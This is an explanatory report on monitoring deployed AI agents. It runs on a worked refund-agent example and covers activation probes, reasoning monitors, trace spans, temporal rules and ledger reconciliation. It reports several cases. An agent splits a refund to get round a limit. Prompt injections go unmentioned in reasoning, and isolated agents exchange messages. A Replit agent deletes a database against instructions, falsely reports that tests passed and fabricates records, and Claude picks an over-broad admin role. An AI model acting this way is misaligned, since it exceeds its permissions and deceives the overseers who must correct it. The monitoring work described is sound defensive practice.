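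Li and colleagues had labels only for whole answers, which didn't show where the harm began, so they trained the probe to treat the first ten tokens as harmless and to give the last ten the whole answer's label. In between, the training penalises frequent changes in the score and any fall in the risk. This assumes that an answer starts harmless and, if it turns harmful, stays harmful. The assumption suits long answers better than short tool calls, where a single wrong number can be enough to cause the harm.

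With Qwen3-8B as the protected model, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.92 on two sets of text prompts. The best of the other methods scored 0.77 and 0.88. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of harmful answers that the probe catches. The probe has 20 million trainable parameters and slowed the generation of 1,024 tokens by 1.9%.

Li and colleagues designed the system for production but tested it on prompts from safety benchmarks, where harmful requests are far more common than in a shop's inbox. Another language model, Kimi-K2, supplied most of the labels, so the scores partly measure agreement with Kimi-K2.

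#### When the model or the questions change

A probe has to be trained on the activations of the model it will protect, although the training text can come from another model. Li and colleagues found that answers written by Qwen3-14B were almost as good for training a probe on Qwen3-8B as that model's own answers, while answers written by a Llama model were notably worse. *PGuard* (2026), a similar system, needs a new selection of layers and new training for each base model, even within one family. A provider that replaces its model therefore needs to allow time to rebuild the probe.

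Probes can detect some errors that semantic entropy misses. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, *The Confidence Manifold* reports 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy did better, averaging 0.790 against 0.687 for a classifier trained on activations. The classifier got worse when the test questions differed from its training questions. These results are compatible because a probe can learn to recognise confident errors from labelled examples but depends on new cases resembling them, whereas semantic entropy needs no labelled examples.

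Activations may also help detect prompt injection. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) claims that an agent's activations carry a sign that it has encountered one. But *PGuard* warns that the sign may be too weak to detect in the activations a probe reads.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or request an action. A second model can check this text for signs of trouble. The text is useful mainly because it can provide reasons that the action doesn't show. A €480 refund for a €48 order is suspicious in any case, but an investigator would check different things if the reasoning contained "the customer returned ten kettles" than if it contained "the email says to add a zero". The reasoning can also make a normal-looking payment suspicious.

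How much it adds depends on what the model writes down. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* has a useful way of sorting this. A judge model sees the reasoning and the action from one step, after a prompt injection has reached the agent, and chooses one of three labels:

- "No deliberation": the reasoning doesn't mention any risk.
- "Recognition but no reaction": the reasoning mentions the risk, but the agent doesn't defend itself successfully and may even carry out the planted instruction.
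- "No failure": the reasoning rejects the instruction, and the action does nothing to further it.

Written reasoning adds most to the record of actions when the model notices a problem and acts anyway. If the refund agent's model writes that a line in the email probably didn't come from the customer, but still requests the payment, a monitor that reads the reasoning could hold the payment. The monitor won't find a warning in the reasoning if the model doesn't deliberate.

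Models' written reasoning often seems to omit any mention of attempts to manipulate them. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) tested models that had to rank options such as rental listings after reading text intended to sway them. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 1,600 pieces of reasoning in each of three main conditions for any remark that the text was an attempt at manipulation. Most models almost never made one. Only Claude Opus 4.8 did so at a consistent rate, which was 10% to 32% when the text came after the listings in the user's message. The rate was 6% to 10% when the text arrived as a search result, which is closer to the situation of an agent reading the output of its tools.

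With rates like these, reasoning that mentions no problem is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose that 1% of the refund agent's runs involve manipulation, and that the reasoning mentions it in 8% of those runs and in none of the others. If a run's reasoning doesn't mention manipulation, the probability that the run involves it falls only from 1% to 0.92%. A mention would be conclusive under these assumptions, and in practice would at least justify reviewing the run.

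The same study found that the models could recognise the planted claim as invented when asked directly. A monitor might therefore learn more by asking a model that question in a separate call than by waiting for the subject to come up. The study did not test this as a monitoring method, and it is unclear how often a model would also flag honest text.

Newer models will not necessarily be easier to monitor in this way. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

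### Changes after a model update

An agent may behave differently after its provider replaces the model or changes the servers that run it, even if the deployer has changed nothing. To detect this, the deployer can run a fixed set of test prompts at regular intervals. Testing only after announced updates is not enough, since Anthropic's 2025 faults came with no new model version.

For an agent, each test prompt should include recorded tool results, so that a change in the order database doesn't affect the outcome. The software must also keep the test from moving money. Suppose the retailer saves 500 past cases with the right decision for each. The old version of the model gets 480 right and the new one gets 465. Some difference would be normal because models vary from run to run, so the retailer should repeat the test on the old version to see how much its score changes.

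The individual cases give more information than the totals. Suppose 25 cases went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right. If the update had made no difference, each of these 35 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur only about 1.7% of the time. The retailer can then read the 25 cases to see what they have in common.

Such a test will miss small or rare faults. Anthropic's routing fault initially sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers. At that rate, an average of four in 500 test prompts would have been misrouted, and some of those would probably still have received acceptable answers. At the peak of 16%, an average of 80 would have been misrouted. Token probabilities, where available, might give an earlier warning, because the probability of the correct amount can fall well before the model starts choosing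 a wrong one.

Fixed prompts also help explain a change in refusals. If the agent starts to decline more customer requests but responds to the fixed prompts as before, the customers' emails have probably changed. If it also declines more of the fixed prompts, the likely cause is a change in the model or a classifier.

The word "drift" is used for both kinds of change, which can cause confusion. Tirupathi and colleagues test a "drift monitor" that checks whether users' prompts have strayed from the intended use. Their best version was right 86% of the time on synthetic prompts about software development. This monitor would not detect a new model that answered the usual prompts badly. Testing the model on a fixed set of prompts, meanwhile, would not show that users had begun asking for something new.

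An update can disrupt the monitors as well as the agent. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* argues that as training makes models more willing to admit ignorance, entropy becomes less useful for detecting dishonest answers, because honest refusals and honest facts both have low entropy. The retailer should therefore record the entropy and classifier scores for its 500 cases along with the decisions. If the scores have shifted but the decisions are as good as before, the alert thresholds need adjusting.

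### What providers and customers can see

Most companies that use a model send and receive text through the provider's interface. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, assumes that a monitor can observe only a model's outputs and limited internal signals such as probabilities. Customers have roughly this level of access, but a provider can also read the model's activations, as the probes in Gemini show.

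Even token-level probabilities are not always available to customers. GPT-4 did not provide them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but they noted on publication that it had since begun to. *Last Step Matters* is therefore too sweeping when it says that it used only models with published weights because closed models do not give access to these probabilities. Customers without access to probabilities can still calculate the count-based version of semantic entropy from repeated answers.

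The table describes the usual case, but a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can see what both the provider and the customer would see.

| Signal | Provider | Customer using an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output text | Yes, within privacy rules | Yes, for its own calls |
| Token probabilities | Yes | Only for some models |
| Semantic entropy from repeated answers | Yes | Yes, by paying for extra calls |
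| Scores of the provider's classifiers | Yes | Usually only the resulting refusal |
| Scores of the customer's own classifiers | No, unless the customer shares them | Yes |
| Activations | Yes | No |
| Written reasoning | Yes | In full, as a summary or not at all, depending on the provider |
| Changes to the model or its servers | Yes | Announced changes, and whatever repeated tests reveal |

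## Signals from the orchestration layer: steps, tool calls, loops and messages between agents

A run can go wrong even if each of the model's outputs looks reasonable by itself. The refund agent might pay before it has looked up the order, repeat a payment after a slow reply, or leave out the customer's name when it asks the other agent about fraud. Such faults show up in the order, number and timing of the steps, which the trace records.

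### How software builds a trace

A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span has a name, start and end times, and a list of labelled values. It also contains the trace's identifier, its own identifier and, unless it is the first span, the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, even if the spans arrive out of order from several servers.

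Monitoring tools can read traces from different agents more easily if the traces all use the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets standards for recording what software does, proposes such names in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A span is the record of one operation. The operation is called `invoke_agent` when software starts an agent, `chat` when it calls a model and `execute_tool` when it runs a tool. Every agent span must include the operation's name and the provider. Where the information exists, it must also include the agent's name and version, the conversation's identifier, the model requested and the type of any error. Recommended fields include the number of input and output tokens and the model that answered. Comparing the two model fields would show if a provider had started to answer with a different version from the one requested.

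The conventions make recording the chat history, the model's output, the system prompt and the list of tools "opt-in", and OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* also lists the contents of tool calls and tool results as opt-in. Without this material, a trace shows that the agent paid a refund but not how much, so nobody could tell from the trace that the agent had refunded €480 for a €48 order.

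The names may still change. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry marked nearly all the agent fields "Development", and only the error type and the server's address and port were "Stable". A notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now directs readers to a separate repository for the generative AI conventions. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and adds that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. (Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells software that exports such traces.)

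OpenTelemetry also tells the makers of existing recording software not to switch to newer field names by default, so two agents in one company can use different names for the same thing. A monitor that looks for the new name would count zero tool calls for an agent that still uses the old one, the same count as for an idle agent. The retailer should store the version of the conventions with each trace and raise an alert when a field disappears.

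### The refund run as a trace

The table shows the run for the cracked kettle, with invented times. The span names follow the pattern in the documentation of Honeycomb, a monitoring software vendor, except that "chat" normally includes the model's name. The data in the last column is recorded only if recording it is opted into.

| No. | Span | Parent | Start (s) | Length (s) | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
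| 1 | invoke_agent refund_agent | – | 0.0 | 9.4 | The customer's email |
| 2 | chat | 1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | Request for the order look-up |
| 3 | execute_tool order_lookup | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | €48, delivered four days ago |
| 4 | chat | 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Question for the fraud agent |
| 5 | invoke_agent fraud_agent | 1 | 3.3 | 2.4 | "Low risk" |
| 6 | chat | 5 | 3.3 | 1.1 | Request for the refund history |
| 7 | execute_tool refund_history | 5 | 4.4 | 0.3 | Two refunds in three years |
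| 8 | chat | 5 | 4.7 | 1.0 | The assessment |
| 9 | chat | 1 | 5.7 | 1.3 | Request for a refund of €48 |
| 10 | execute_tool pay_refund | 1 | 7.0 | 0.6 | Transaction number |
| 11 | chat | 1 | 7.6 | 1.7 | Reply to the customer |

A parent link shows which operation started another, but not where the second operation's data came from. For example, the tree doesn't show that the €48 in span 10 came from span 3, so a monitor has to compare the contents of the two spans to find out.

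Software also produces spans only where someone has set it up to do so. Honeycomb advises that the calling agent record the hand-over (span 5) and the called agent record its own steps (spans 6 to 8). If another company ran the fraud agent and did not share its records, the retailer's trace would contain only the question, a 2.4-second wait and the reply.

### Loops and retries

In a retry, the software repeats a failed tool call, while in a loop the model keeps issuing the same call. If the software records each attempt, a retry appears in the trace as several tool spans in a row, whereas a loop has a model call between them. Retries matter most for tools that take actions. If a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, a retry can pay the customer twice.

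Token counts are a sensitive sign of a loop, because the software sends the model the whole history again at each call. If every step adds 500 tokens, n calls use 500 × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens. A run with 4 calls uses 5,000 tokens, and a run with 40 calls uses 410,000, which is 82 times as many.

Agents sometimes have a legitimate reason to repeat a call, such as waiting for a courier's system to update a delivery. A more precise rule counts calls that repeat both the arguments and the result of an earlier call, and allows more of them for tools that agents normally use for waiting.

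Loops can last a long time if nobody is watching for them. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study summarised by Marín and Chaudhary (2026) in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Shapira and colleagues ran autonomous agents in a live laboratory while testers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The study documented eleven failure cases, including loops that consumed resources for nine days. In other cases, agents disclosed 124 email records to unauthorised people, gave up control of a whole system after accepting a false identity, or corrupted one another through shared channels. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, the study doesn't show how often such failures happen.

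Monitors that check only finished runs would also miss a nine-day loop while it was running. Recording software usually sends a span when the operation ends, so the top span, which covers the whole run, would not arrive until the loop had stopped. The retailer therefore also needs an alert for runs that stay open too long. The refund agent normally finishes in about ten seconds, so a ten-minute limit would rarely cause a false alarm.

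### Tool calls out of order or outside the task

The simplest check compares each tool call with a list of the tools the task requires. A refund, for example, requires an order lookup, a fraud check and a payment. If the agent can also change the account that refunds are paid into, a call to that tool deserves attention when the customer has only reported a cracked kettle.

Such a list is hard to write for an agent with open-ended tasks, like a coding agent. The company can instead count how often one tool follows another in past runs and flag rare pairs. But rare steps are often harmless. For example, Bühler and colleagues found an unnecessary web search in a run that passed every test.

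The order of tool calls can matter even when every tool is on the list, and a count of calls would miss it. An agent that pays the refund before looking up the order uses the same tools as the run in the table and may make the same correct payment, but it pays without knowing what the customer bought.

### Denied permissions

When a system refuses an agent's payment request, the ledger shows no payment, but the trace contains a tool call with an error. The trace is therefore a better record than the ledger of what the agent tried to do.

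A single denial often means only that an employee set a permission wrongly. The agent's next action is more informative. It may report the problem, repeat the request, or look for another way to get the same result. For example, if the shop's €200 limit blocks a €250 refund, the agent might request five refunds of €50 instead. The software would accept all five, and only the sequence shows that they get around the limit.

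Honeycomb recommends copying the error status of a failed tool call to its parent span so that staff can find affected runs without opening every step. But this would also flag a run that recovered from a brief time-out, so a monitor for denials should check the error type as well as the status.

### Lost or altered memory

Within a run, the model's input normally grows from call to call as the software adds results. A fall in input tokens means the software has removed or shortened something. This can be intentional, since software often summarises a long history to keep it within the model's limit. A sudden increase in such falls across many runs would be more worrying. Counting them might have revealed the 2026 fault in Claude Code that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, if the deleted reasoning was long enough to reduce the input noticeably. Caching by the provider should not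 affect the count, because OpenTelemetry includes cached tokens in its input token total.

Token counts don't help detect a false note, because the misfiled "parcel lost, refund without return" adds only a few tokens to the input. To find it, the software would have to store each note with the run that wrote it and the order it concerns. A monitor could then check whether that order belongs to the customer the note is filed under. Wang lists memory operations among those the current conventions cover, so a trace can at least show when an agent used its memory.

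### Hand-offs between agents

The refund agent relies on the fraud agent's answer, so it matters how the fraud agent arrived at it. In the table, the fraud agent looks up the customer's refund history (span 7) before answering "low risk". If that span were missing, the answer would have no visible basis, even if its wording were the same. Other signs of trouble are an unanswered question, two agents that keep passing the same task back and forth, and a reply about a different customer.

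Finding these signs requires knowing which agent did what. Honeycomb asks for a separate name for each agent, because its display labels spans without an agent name "Unknown".

MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems (Cemri et al., 2025), lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. A trace shows some of these directly, such as an agent repeating a step it has already completed. Others take more knowledge to recognise. If one agent fails to pass on information that another needs, the trace contains only a shorter message, and whoever reads it has to know what the message should have included.

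Recording the steps does not show which one caused a failure. The best combination of methods in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* found the right step in half of the failed runs, so a model's answer can suggest where to start reading the trace but does not establish the cause.

### Temporal rules

Many of these checks concern the order of events. Runtime verification is a way to write them precisely. It compares a running program with a formal specification, one event at a time. "No refund before an order look-up" becomes

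refundᵢ ⇒ O lookupᵢ

where refundᵢ is true if the agent requests a refund at step i, and the operator O means "at this step or an earlier one". The arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well. The run in the table satisfies the rule at span 10 because the look-up finished at span 3. The monitor has to remember only one yes-or-no value for each order. It should set that value when a look-up succeeds, because a request for a look-up gives the agent no information.

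Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, presents AgenticRV, a system that connects monitors of different kinds to the same agent. It works in four steps:

1. Adapters turn model calls, tool calls and messages to other agents into events with a common format.
2. Each monitor receives only the fields it needs, translated into its own form of input.
3. The monitors return verdicts, which the software converts to permit, reject, inconclusive or error.
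4. A policy combines the verdicts and chooses a reaction, such as allowing or blocking the action.

The policy can block an action only where an adapter holds the request before the action runs. An adapter that only records an event can't undo it.

#### Two monitors on one agent

Ferrando's example is an agent that responds to computer failures. It may carry out a risky repair only if somebody approved the repair within the previous six steps and the agent saved a checkpoint within the previous three. It must not send out reports that contain secrets. A monitor based on the Reelay tool checks these rules, but it receives only true-or-false values, not the report's text. A second monitor checks the text and its destination but receives no information about approvals.

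Scripts drove the agent through seven sequences of actions with 34 decisions, of which six were unsafe.

| Monitors in use | Unsafe actions stopped (of 6) | Safe actions stopped (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Just the Reelay monitor | 4 | 0 |
| Just the monitor that reads reports | 4 | 0 |
| Both together | 6 | 0 |

Reelay alone let through a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report that the software had wrongly labelled harmless. The report monitor let through one repair without approval and another whose approval had expired. Each monitor lacked the information to catch the cases it missed.

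#### What a monitor needs to receive

Ferrando states the general condition. Let τ and τ′ be two possible histories of a run, obs(τ) the part of a history that reaches the monitor, and b(τ) the correct answer to the monitor's question. A monitor can be exact only if, for all such pairs,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′)

For the monitor to always be right, histories that look the same to it must have the same correct answer. If the refund monitor receives tool names but no order numbers, it can't distinguish an agent that looked up and refunded a kettle from one that looked up the kettle but refunded a television.

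In another of Ferrando's experiments, the agent needed approval for each incident before it could send a report about it. When the monitors had the incident's identifier, they blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. Without it, they allowed a report about one incident after an approval for a different one. A monitor that received only the events from the tool protocol blocked both safe reports, because those events did not include approvals.

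Filtering can also distort rules that count steps. If a rule requires approval within the last six steps and the software drops routine events to save space, an old approval appears more recent than it is. AgenticRV doesn't treat a model's own statement that someone has approved an action as approval. The application has to supply that fact from a trusted source.

#### After a blocked request

A rule that has stopped one bad action can go on to block correct ones. If the rule is that the agent must never have requested an unapproved payment, one such request breaks it permanently, even if the software blocked the payment. A policy that blocks whenever a rule is broken would then refuse every later payment in the run, including correct ones. Ferrando's monitor instead checks whether the current request is permissible, given what has happened so far. In the tests, it allowed a harmless report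 after it had blocked a secret one. Resetting the monitor after each block would be a poor alternative because it would also delete the approvals.

Concurrent runs are harder to monitor. Two refund runs for one order could both check for an earlier refund, both find none, and both pay. Ferrando's proof that such a monitor prevents unsafe actions assumes that every action passes through it and that no other action occurs between the check and the execution. The experiments did not include concurrent tasks.

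The results also don't show how much safer real agents would become. Ferrando fixed the correct decisions in advance and used scripts to choose the actions, and the rule for secrets matched one particular string. Four further runs used a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, but one run per scenario is too few to estimate rates. The results show that two different kinds of monitor can control one agent together, and that leaving out a single identifier is enough to let an unsafe action through.

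Someone still has to write the rules, and Ferrando suggested in 2025 that language models could help by translating plain-language requirements into formal ones, with people and conventional tools checking the result. This would work better for "no refund before an order look-up" than for "be generous to loyal customers", because the second has no agreed meaning.

### Predicting risk from the sequence

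A temporal rule gives no warning while every step is still permissible. ProbGuard is a system that estimates how likely a run is to become unsafe later. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The system counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and estimates the probability of each move as

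P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number of observed moves out of state i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow state i. The constant α, which Wang and colleagues set to 1, keeps possible but unobserved moves from getting a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The system uses it to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a chosen threshold.

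For the refund agent, with invented probabilities, the calculation is short. After reading an email, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.9 or asks for an account change with probability 0.1. An unsafe payment follows with probability 0.01 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so the risk at the start is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039

The risk is 0.3 once the monitor has registered the request for an account change. If the monitor alerted at any risk above 0.1, it would first alert at the account change, before any money had moved. It would warn of 77% of the unsafe payments (0.03 out of 0.039), and 30% of its alerts would be correct. The other 23% of unsafe payments would come from runs that began with an ordinary look-up.

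#### ProbGuard's results

Wang and colleagues tested the system on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. When the estimated probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the system either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Reaction and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs per 100 completed tasks |
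|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | 68 |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 60 |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 52 |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 26 |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 25 |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 29 |

The strictest setting reduced unsafe runs by 94%, but much of that reduction came from the agent doing less, since it completed only about a tenth of its tasks. Moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 halved both the unsafe runs and the completed tasks, so the ratio between them hardly changed. A warning in the prompt kept the agent far more useful at nearly the same ratio, but left five times as many unsafe runs as the strictest setting.

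Wang and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to a simulated self-driving system, which contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, though in two of the seven scenarios the warning came less than half a second ahead. At a threshold of 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but raised false alarms on all the safe drives.

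#### How far the estimates can be trusted

Each model came from only 30 runs per task or scenario, which is very few for estimating the probability of rare harms. If 30 moves out of some state were all safe and the only other possible move was an unsafe payment, the formula would give the unsafe payment a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. That would be about 300 times too high if the true rate were 1 in 10,000. The retailer has many more runs to learn from, but someone must first determine which of them ended in an unsafe payment.

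For the driving tests, Wang and colleagues calculate that 185 to 1,016 runs would give an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence. That margin may be acceptable where violations are common, but it would be useless for the refund agent's starting risk of 0.039, because the true risk could be zero or more than three times the estimate.

The Markov assumption can also cause the system to underestimate risk. If the agent changes the account and then looks up the order, its latest state is "order looked up", and the estimated risk drops back to 0.01 although the new account is still in place. Adding the fact "account changed during this run" to the state description would solve this. But each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and the system needs enough past runs for each state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that omitting relevant history from the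 state description will bias the estimates, and that their statistical guarantees do not cover this error.

A temporal rule is the better choice for the retailer where the policy is clear, as with a refund before a look-up. It needs no past cases of harm and works from the first day. Prediction is more useful for combinations of permitted steps that often end badly, such as an account change followed by a refund. The retailer has to recalibrate it when the agent changes, because ProbGuard learns its probabilities before deployment and doesn't update them while the agent runs.

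### Signals that no single run contains

Some patterns appear only across runs. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of a $4,800 transfer, which is normal once but points to fraud if five in a row go to the same destination. They criticise systems that judge each request without considering earlier ones. A monitor would have to group traces by customer, payment account or delivery address to notice fifty refunds to one customer.

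The mix of tool calls can also change without any single run looking strange. Marín and Chaudhary's system, RiskGate, compares recent behaviour with a reference period by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

where pₖ is the recent share of tool k and qₖ its share in the reference period. If the two mixes are identical, D is 0. In an invented example, order look-ups, fraud questions, refunds and account changes normally make up 34%, 33%, 32% and 1% of the refund agent's tool calls, and today they make up 33%, 31%, 31% and 5%. The divergence is 0.041, and it is positive only because of the term for account changes. The retailer would need to calculate D for many normal days to know whether 0.041 is unusual, and then read some of the runs to find the reason. A new policy on refunds could have the same effect as an attack. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet measured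 how well RiskGate performs.

Agents may also influence one another through channels not intended for hand-offs. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI security test, not a customer deployment. The refund agent's customer notes are a possible channel of this kind, because one run writes them and another reads them weeks later. If the software records which run wrote each note, a monitor can link the two runs' traces and count how many later runs have relied on the same note.

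## Signals from the application: effects, permissions and people's reactions

The trace of the €48 refund contains a transaction number, which the payment system returns when it accepts a request. If the customer's bank rejects the payment two days later, only the payment ledger shows that the refund failed. The trace still looks like a success because the run ended before the rejection.

Some other events also leave their clearest record at the application layer:

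- A record changes or disappears. The agent marks an order as refunded, and a rule in the database then cancels the warranty on everything else in the order. The trace contains the first change but not the second.
- Money moves twice. An employee pays a refund by hand without knowing that the agent has already paid it.
- Data leaves the company. The agent answers a customer, and a forwarding rule on the mail server sends a copy to an outside supplier.
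- Someone else uses the agent's credentials. A thief copies its password and logs in to the payment system at night. No run is open, so there is no trace.

### Effects, authority and human responses

Signals from these records fall into three groups. Effects are the changes an agent makes, such as a refund that an employee later reverses. Authority signals come from comparing the permissions the agent uses with those it has. Human responses are the approvals, interruptions, corrections and complaints of people who work with the agent or depend on it.

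| Signal | Family | What may be wrong | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee reverses a refund | Effect | The agent paid the wrong amount or person | The customer decided to keep the kettle |
| Two payments for one order | Effect | The software repeated a payment | The order contained two broken items |
| First use of a permission in months | Authority | The agent is acting outside its task | A customer made an unusual request |
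| Payment from the agent's account with no open run | Authority | Someone has copied its password | The software lost the trace |
| An employee rejects a refund that needs approval | Human response | The agent proposes wrong amounts | The employee is stricter than the policy |
| A customer writes again after the reply | Human response | The reply didn't solve the problem | The customer is saying thank you |

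### Late and incomplete evidence

A reversed refund is a much more direct sign of harm than a low token probability, because it usually means that money went where it shouldn't have. It also comes late, so risk managers call such measures lagging indicators.

The delay can make a chart misleading. Suppose that employees eventually reverse 500 of every 100,000 refunds, but only 100 of them within a week of payment, and that the last reversals take six weeks. A chart of reversal rates by week of payment would always show the lowest rate for the latest week, at 0.1% against 0.5% for the oldest weeks. The retailer can avoid this by comparing refunds at the same age, such as seven days after payment. If a fault doubled the number of wrong payments, the seven-day count would rise from about 100 to about 200, so the retailer would see the change after one week instead of six. This works only if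 employees process reversals at their usual speed. A backlog after a holiday could hide the increase.

Customers report some kinds of error more often than others. A customer who receives €4.80 instead of €48 will probably write again, but one who receives €480 probably won't. Suppose the agent underpays 100 customers and overpays another 100, and that 60 of the underpaid customers and 2 of the overpaid ones complain. Underpayments would then account for 97% of the complaints but only half of the errors. The retailer would have to check the ledger to find the overpayments.

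Reversals, like the complaints about Claude Code, are not enough to identify a cause. An employee may reverse a refund because the model misread the email, or because the order database contained the wrong price. An investigator can use the trace to tell which happened if the payment system stores the run's identifier with each ledger entry.

### Reconciliation: comparing the agent's reports with the ledger

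The retailer can find some wrong payments before anyone complains. Accountants reconcile two sets of books by matching their entries one by one, and the same method works for an agent's reports:

1. A program collects every refund the agent reported, with the order number, transaction number and amount.
2. It reads the ledger directly, without going through the agent.
3. It matches the two lists by transaction number, or by order number if there is no transaction number.
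4. After allowing time for slow payments, it lists everything that doesn't match.

One invented day might look like this, with the ledger limited to payments from the agent's account:

| Result | Refunds |
|---|---|
| Reported and paid, same amount | 14,960 |
| Reported but not in the ledger | 30 |
| In the ledger but not reported | 12 |
| Reported and paid, different amounts | 10 |

The agent reported 15,000 refunds, and the ledger contains 14,982. The totals differ by only 18, but 52 refunds need attention, including 30 that the agent reported but the ledger lacks and 12 that the ledger contains but the agent did not report. If 25 of the 30 missing payments arrive the next day, five customers have still read that they got their money back when they did not. The 12 unreported payments may be more serious, because someone who has the agent's password could have made them.

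Reconciliation finds only disagreements between the lists. If the agent reports a refund of €480 for a €48 kettle and the payment system pays €480, the lists match. To catch this error, the program needs a third list with the price of each order. The lists must also be independent, because if the agent could write its own ledger entries, a false report could appear in both.

#### Replit's deleted database

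In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service for building software by describing it in ordinary language, deleted a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to change nothing. The database contained data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025).

The agent's messages didn't reveal the loss. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent had claimed its tests passed, and that he caught the problem "when our batch processing failed". Batch processing handles many records in one job, and its failure was an application-layer signal that contradicted the agent's report.

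The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) recounts that the agent also told Lemkin he could not restore the database, but the restoration worked. Lemkin said the agent had created a 4,000-record database of fictional people. Such a database could pass a check that only counted records, so reconciling data means comparing the contents with an independent source, such as a backup.

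When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when queries returned nothing. An investigator should treat this reply, which Nolan describes as an admission, as a lead to check against the database's own log, because the same agent had been wrong about the tests and the recovery. Most of the story comes from Lemkin's posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

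### Permissions granted and permissions used

Let G be the set of permissions an agent has, U the set it has used in the past 90 days, and N the set its task needs. Two differences between these sets are worth tracking:

G ∖ U = permissions the agent has but hasn't used

U ∖ N = permissions the agent has used but didn't need

Suppose the refund agent has 12 permissions and has used five. The seven unused ones include changing a customer's payout account and exporting the customer list. They increase the damage the agent could do if someone manipulated it. The retailer could remove them, though it may need one for a rare event such as a product recall. If it keeps any of them, the first use of each should trigger an alert.

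The second difference is harder to measure because someone has to decide what the task needs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an Anthropic employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and Anthropic's classifier stopped the action. In a log of role changes, the change might have looked like ordinary administration, because the mismatch is clear only when the role is compared with the request.

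Permissions are a weak standard for judging an agent's actions if people grant them too freely, because an agent with broad permissions can do a lot of damage without exceeding them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5% and rules that are nearly as broad at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

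Survey figures suggest that agents do exceed their permissions. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites research by SailPoint, which sells software for managing access. In that research, 39% of respondents said that agents had accessed unauthorised systems, and 33% said that they had accessed inappropriate data. These figures don't measure how often agents do this, because they come from people's answers rather than access logs.

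### Approvals and interruptions

People's reactions can reveal problems that no rule covers, but they depend on how closely people pay attention. Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, reprinted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), measured how users supervise agents. It covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and through Anthropic's public API, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Its approval figures cover interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

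The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports how two rates differed between new and experienced users:

| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40%, after roughly 750 sessions |
| Steps that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users both approve more and interrupt more. Someone who approves each action by hand can stop a bad one by refusing it, but someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt. Part of the increase in interruptions could therefore reflect a change in how people object rather than how often.

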